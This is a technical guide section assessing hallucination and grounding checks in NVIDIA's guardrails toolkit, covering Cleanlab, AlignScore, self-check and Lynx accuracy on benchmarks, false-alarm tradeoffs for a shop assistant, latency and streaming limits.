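NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* demonstrates the check on an online shop's assistant, with the shop's policy in the prompt and a cutoff of 0.7. In the first case, a customer asks for a refund on a disappointing but not defective purchase. The assistant replies that unused and unworn items may be eligible, except perhaps final-sale items. The reply scores 0.92 and passes, although it omits the policy's 30-day limit and could mislead a customer who is past it.

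Another customer asks about returning nose rings. The assistant replies that jewellery, including nose rings, can't be returned. The reply scores 0.58 and the rail blocks it, which is useful because the policy excludes only earrings and doesn't mention nose rings.

The third customer asks for a phone number. The policy doesn't contain one, so the assistant replies that it can't provide a number but can help with questions. This reply scores 0.45, and the rail blocks it as well. The block looks more like a false alarm than a success, because the assistant invented nothing, but NVIDIA presents it as a success because the policy didn't support the reply. The harm is small if the customer is then transferred to a person, as promised in NVIDIA's sample fallback message, but if the shop has no staff available, the customer only gets a different refusal.

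These are three selected examples from a demonstration by Cleanlab, a vendor in NVIDIA's programme for startups. They show how the rail behaves but don't include error rates.

Developers should also check that the service is still available. Handshake, a careers network that supplies training data to AI laboratories, bought Cleanlab in January 2026. In *Letter from the CEO*, Northcutt (2026) wrote that the company would now focus on producing training data, and did not mention the future of the scoring service. In August 2026, Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* still described the service and invited developers to start using it. If the service closes, the code for the scoring method may help. Cleanlab published it under an open-source licence in December 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)*.

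NVIDIA still ships the Cleanlab integration, but version 0.24.0 changed the name of its action. According to the release notes, custom flows in the older version of Colang must now use underscores in the name. The Cleanlab guide's sample for changing the cutoff still uses spaces, so a developer who copies it into a current version will need to replace them with underscores. A test call with a real key would show whether the service still responds.

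## How accurate the checks are and how much delay they add

NVIDIA's main accuracy test of the fact-checking rails dates from November 2023, with one more model added in March 2024. It compared the two sizes of AlignScore with the self-check, which was tested with four judging models.

### NVIDIA's test on MS MARCO

NVIDIA drew 100 questions at random from MS MARCO, a public reading-comprehension dataset. Each question came with a passage and a correct answer. A language model then rewrote each correct answer into a wrong one, which gave 100 grounded answers and 100 ungrounded ones.

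| Checker | Grounded answers accepted | Ungrounded answers rejected | Overall accuracy | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 92% | 69% | 80.5% | 188.8 ms |
| Self-check, gpt-3.5-turbo | 76% | 89% | 82.5% | 435.1 ms |
| Self-check, text-davinci-003 | 70% | 93% | 81.5% | 272.2 ms |
| Self-check, gemini-1.0-pro | 92% | 93% | 92.5% | 704.5 ms |
| AlignScore-base | 81% | 88% | 84.5% | 23.0 ms, in memory |
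| AlignScore-large | 87% | 90% | 88.5% | 46.0 ms, in memory |

The judging models gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and text-davinci-003 are one point apart in overall accuracy, but they make different kinds of errors. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct missed 31 of the 100 ungrounded answers and rejected 8 good answers, while text-davinci-003 missed only 7 ungrounded answers but rejected 30 good ones. Changing the judging model could therefore take a system from too many wrong answers to too many refusals with little change in overall accuracy.

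Some of the gaps are also too small to rely on. AlignScore-large judged 177 of the 200 answers correctly and gpt-3.5-turbo judged 165 correctly, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals of about 83% to 92% and about 77% to 87%. If the two checkers' errors were unrelated, the interval for the six-point difference would run from about −1 to 13 points. Both checkers judged the same answers, so comparing their results answer by answer could show whether the difference is real, but the published totals aren't enough for that.

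The AlignScore rows use a threshold of 0.7, so a developer who keeps the older default of 0.5 should expect fewer false alarms and more misses. If NVIDIA chose 0.7 using these 200 answers, the rows also slightly overstate AlignScore's accuracy. The self-check rows are more outdated because all four judging models are several generations old.

### How NVIDIA made the wrong answers

In NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.evaluate.evaluate_factcheck*, a model "acts as an adversary" by modifying the correct answer to make it wrong. In their 2023 version of the test, Rebedea and colleagues used text-davinci-003 for this and asked for answers that looked similar to the correct ones but lacked support in the evidence.

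A model told to make a short answer wrong will probably change its central fact, such as "30 days" to "60 days". An assistant's unintended errors tend to be different. It may give the correct return period but wrongly add free shipping, or merge the rules for members and ordinary customers. These errors can be harder to find because they often appear in a longer answer that is otherwise correct.

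Many other tests have the same weakness. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) notes that most hallucination benchmarks use language models to generate the wrong responses. RAGTruth is an exception because its hallucinations come from models' ordinary answers.

Developers can run NVIDIA's test on their own data with the command `nemoguardrails evaluate fact-checking`. It reads a file of questions, answers and evidence, and generates wrong answers for the test unless the developer turns that off. The default is 50 samples, which is too few for a precise estimate. If a checker got 45 of 50 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be about 79% to 96%.

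### What the error rates mean for a shop

Suppose the shop's assistant gives 1,000 answers and 50 are ungrounded. With AlignScore-large's figures, the rail catches 45 of the 50 ungrounded answers, but it also blocks 13% of the 950 grounded ones, or about 124. Only about 27% of the roughly 169 blocked answers are ungrounded.

In general, if b is the share of answers that are ungrounded, c the share of those that the rail catches and f the share of good answers that it blocks:

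share of blocked answers that are bad = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

| Ungrounded answers per 1,000 | Caught | Good answers blocked | Share of blocked answers that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 129 | 7% |
| 50 | 45 | 124 | 27% |
| 200 | 180 | 104 | 63% |

In the middle row, the rail still reduces the share of ungrounded answers from 5% to 0.6%. About 831 answers reach customers, and 5 of them are ungrounded. But the rail also refuses roughly one good answer in eight. A shop that passes refused customers to a person may accept that, while one with no staff on hand probably won't.

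A better main model makes the tradeoff worse, because it writes fewer bad answers for the rail to catch but the false alarms remain. This is a reason to turn on `check_facts` only for the kinds of questions the assistant often gets wrong, where b is higher.

### Lynx on HaluBench

NVIDIA's test did not include Lynx. The main figures for Lynx come from its makers, Ravi and colleagues, who tested it on HaluBench, their own benchmark of about 15,000 answers from six sources. The table gives the accuracy of the larger Lynx model, the Llama 3 model it is based on, and GPT-4o.

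| Source | Lynx 70B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o | Source also in Lynx's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 88.4% | 87.0% | 87.9% | No |
| RAGTruth | 80.2% | 83.8% | 84.3% | Yes |
| FinanceBench | 81.4% | 72.7% | 85.3% | Probably not |
| DROP | 86.4% | 69.4% | 84.3% | Yes |
| CovidQA | 97.5% | 85.0% | 95.0% | Yes |
| PubMedQA | 90.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% | Yes |
| Average | 87.4% | 80.1% | 86.5% | |

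The 8B version averaged 82.9%, Claude 3 Sonnet 78.8% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.7%. Ravi and colleagues write that the 70B model had the highest accuracy on every task, but GPT-4o scored higher on RAGTruth and FinanceBench in their table.

Four of the six sources also supplied Lynx's training data. The training examples came from separate parts of those datasets, so Lynx had not seen the test questions. But it had seen the same kinds of document, and also the same kind of error, because GPT-4o altered correct answers in the same way for training and testing. Lynx improved most over Llama 3 on DROP and CovidQA, where both the documents and the errors resembled its training data. It also improved by 8.7 points on FinanceBench, so at least some of what Lynx learned carries over to new documents, although GPT-4o wrote those errors too. (The paper's introduction lists FinanceBench as a training source,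 but its description of the training set does not.)

On RAGTruth, where the errors occurred naturally, training made the model worse. Only 160 of the 900 RAGTruth answers contain hallucinations, so a checker that passed every answer would score 82.2%, two percentage points more than Lynx. When Ravi and colleagues added 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data, accuracy on RAGTruth rose to 85.8%, but the released Lynx model does not have that extra training.

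### Tests on natural errors

An outside test of the 8B version shows the gap more clearly. *From Detection to Diagnosis* reports 81.1% accuracy on RAGTruth, whose errors occurred naturally, but an average recall across good and bad answers of only 58.9%. Passing every answer would score 50% on that measure. These figures and the paper's other two scores exactly match one split of the 900 answers, in which Lynx caught 39 of the 160 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 49 of the 740 good ones. The same model got 87% right on HaluEval, where a language model wrote the errors on request.

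At those rates, a check on the shop's 1,000 answers would catch 12 of the 50 bad ones and block about 63 good ones. The larger Lynx model may do better, and a shop's questions differ from those in RAGTruth, but a developer should not expect the check to be as accurate in production as on HaluBench.

Some other checkers do much better on natural errors. *HalluGuard* uses LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, which is also what NVIDIA's overall figure amounts to. The average scores were 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a prompted general model, 77.4% for the specialist MiniCheck-7B, 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 76.5% for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3. On the RAGTruth portion, these four scored between 82% and 86%. Lynx 8B's 58.9% is also a balanced accuracy,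 but it is for whole answers, so the two tests are only roughly comparable.

The 77% results also don't prove that these newer models are worse than AlignScore-large, which scored 88.5% on MS MARCO. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that benchmarks define and measure hallucination so differently that their scores are hard to compare. Even HalluGuard's results vary widely by source, with the four models scoring about 60% on ExpertQA and about 89% on REVEAL.

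Recent figures for AlignScore itself are scarcer. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* gives it an AUROC of 0.87, but attributes that figure to the original 2023 paper.

The usability of the self-check can depend on which model does the judging. *K-FinHallu* (2026) tested prompted models on conversations about Korean finance, with documents as evidence. Llama-3.1-8B caught 96% of the hallucinated responses, but its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 88% of the good ones. Llama-3.3-70B caught 86% and flagged about 42% of the good ones. A shop assistant that used the smaller model as its judge would refuse nearly everything. Korean finance is a hard setting for these models, and newer ones should do better, but by default the self-check uses the application's main model as the judge, whatever its size.

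The wording of the prompt affects detection on some datasets. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev, a model trained to give calibrated decisions. On RAGTruth, Jev's AUROC rose from 0.788 with a generic question to 0.880 with a question about faithfulness to the source. On LLM-AggreFact, the best generic wording did almost as well as the best targeted one. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark of financial filings on which detection got worse as the evidence grew longer.

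Human checks of a judge's verdicts on real conversations have found better agreement. In *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026), a model's verdicts on hallucination matched those of human experts in 88% of 60 turns. That is a small sample, and if few of the turns contained hallucinations, the model could have agreed often while missing most of them.

No independent test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run NVIDIA's rails as shipped, with their own prompts, thresholds and flows. *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes sampling consistency, but it compares families of research methods rather than products. Benchmarks with "guardrail" in the title mostly concern safety. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril et al., 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails. Its summary describes the results as covering safety performance, cost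 and latency, and does not mention grounding. Artificial Analysis made a guardrail benchmark with NVIDIA, in which the examples of bad output are harmful responses, data leaks and toxicity.

Lynx is also unlikely to improve. Patronus AI has retired it as a product, along with the company's evaluation platform, according to a notice on its web page for the paper by Ravi and colleagues. Developers who planned to use the hosted Patronus check may want to confirm that it still works.

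### How long one check takes

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports that the average response took 0.91 seconds without guardrails and 1.44 seconds with content safety, jailbreak and topic control checks. These figures don't include fact-checking.

AlignScore's times of 23 and 46 milliseconds apply when the model is loaded in the calling program's memory, but the toolkit sends each answer to a separate AlignScore server, which took about 220 milliseconds in NVIDIA's measurements. Through a server, AlignScore was faster than three of the four judging models in the MS MARCO test but slower than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which took 189 milliseconds. The same guide nevertheless calls AlignScore "much faster than the self-check method". Much of the 220 milliseconds is overhead from the web service, so developers should time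 their own set-up. Longer answers and more evidence will also take longer to check, because AlignScore compares every sentence of the answer with every chunk of evidence.

The self-check needs one extra model call, which is short if the judge replies only "yes" or "no" but much longer if the judge is a reasoning model. In NVIDIA's half-second test, Llama-3.1-70B produced about 113 tokens a second without rails. At that speed, a judge that used its whole default allowance of 1,024 tokens would take about nine seconds.

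Lynx also makes one call, but it writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The larger Lynx is the same size as Llama-3.1-70B, so at the same speed 150 tokens of reasoning would add about 1.3 seconds. Ravi and colleagues allowed up to 600 tokens in their tests, which would take more than five seconds. They ran the 70B model on eight H100 GPUs. The 8B version should be faster and cheaper, but it has done poorly at detecting natural errors.

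These checks add to the delay from the toolkit's other steps. Rebedea and colleagues reported in 2023 that labelling the question, choosing the next step and writing the answer together took about three times as long as a normal model call. The three calls run in sequence because each depends on the one before.

### The hallucination rail's extra calls

The hallucination rail generates two extra answers and a verdict for every answer it checks. Checking long answers therefore takes a lot of computation, because the main model generates three versions of each.

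The delay depends on whether the two extra answers arrive together. The version that Mintlify documents needs a model that supports the `n` parameter, a setting that returns several answers from a single request. The service can then generate both at once, so the customer waits for roughly one more answer plus the verdict, which can't start until the judge has the extra answers.

If an answer takes 0.9 seconds and a verdict takes 0.2, the rail adds about 1.1 seconds when the provider generates the extra answers at the same time, which more than doubles the wait. If the provider generates them one after the other, the rail adds about 2 seconds. On a current version, a developer can check the call log to see which applies.

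### Streamed answers

Many chatbots stream their answers, showing words as the model produces them, so the customer starts reading before the answer is finished. An output check interferes with streaming because it cannot evaluate text the model has not yet written.

According to NVIDIA, the toolkit buffers a streamed answer and checks it in chunks. This works better for detecting abusive language than for checking grounding. The first chunk might contain "You have 30 days to return it", which passes, and the next might add an unsupported offer of free shipping. The customer may have read the first chunk by the time the rail blocks the second. A chunk can also end in the middle of a claim, which makes it hard to compare with a policy page. The hallucination rail has a further difficulty because it would be comparing a fragment with two complete answers.

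The self-check may also cover only the first chunk, because its flow switches `check_facts` off each time it runs. Developers who stream should test this by planting an error near the end of a long answer. For short answers about return periods, it is simpler to turn streaming off and let the customer wait for the complete, checked answer.

Running several output rails at the same time further reduces the delay. With `rails.output.parallel` enabled, a fact check and a harmful-content check together take about as long as the slower of the two. If one blocks the answer, the system doesn't wait for the other.

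### Fact checks and the faster engine

IORails is the faster of the toolkit's two engines. It can start generating the model's answer while the input rails are still checking the question, and discard the answer if a rail blocks the question. It can also limit how many requests run at once and report detailed timing metrics.

None of this is available with AlignScore, Lynx, or the self-checks for facts and hallucination, which all need LLMRails, according to NVIDIA's support table from August 2026. By default, the whole configuration falls back to LLMRails, so if the shop uses even one fact-checking flow, its safety checks also lose their head start.

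Most shops would lose little, because other parts of a document-based assistant need LLMRails anyway. IORails does not retrieve documents or run dialogue flows, including the flow that sets `check_facts` for questions about returns. The loss mainly affects developers who fetch documents in their own code and use the toolkit only for its input and output checks.

Two related checks do run on IORails, Cleanlab's trustworthiness score and AutoAlign's `autoalign factcheck output`, because neither reads `relevant_chunks`.
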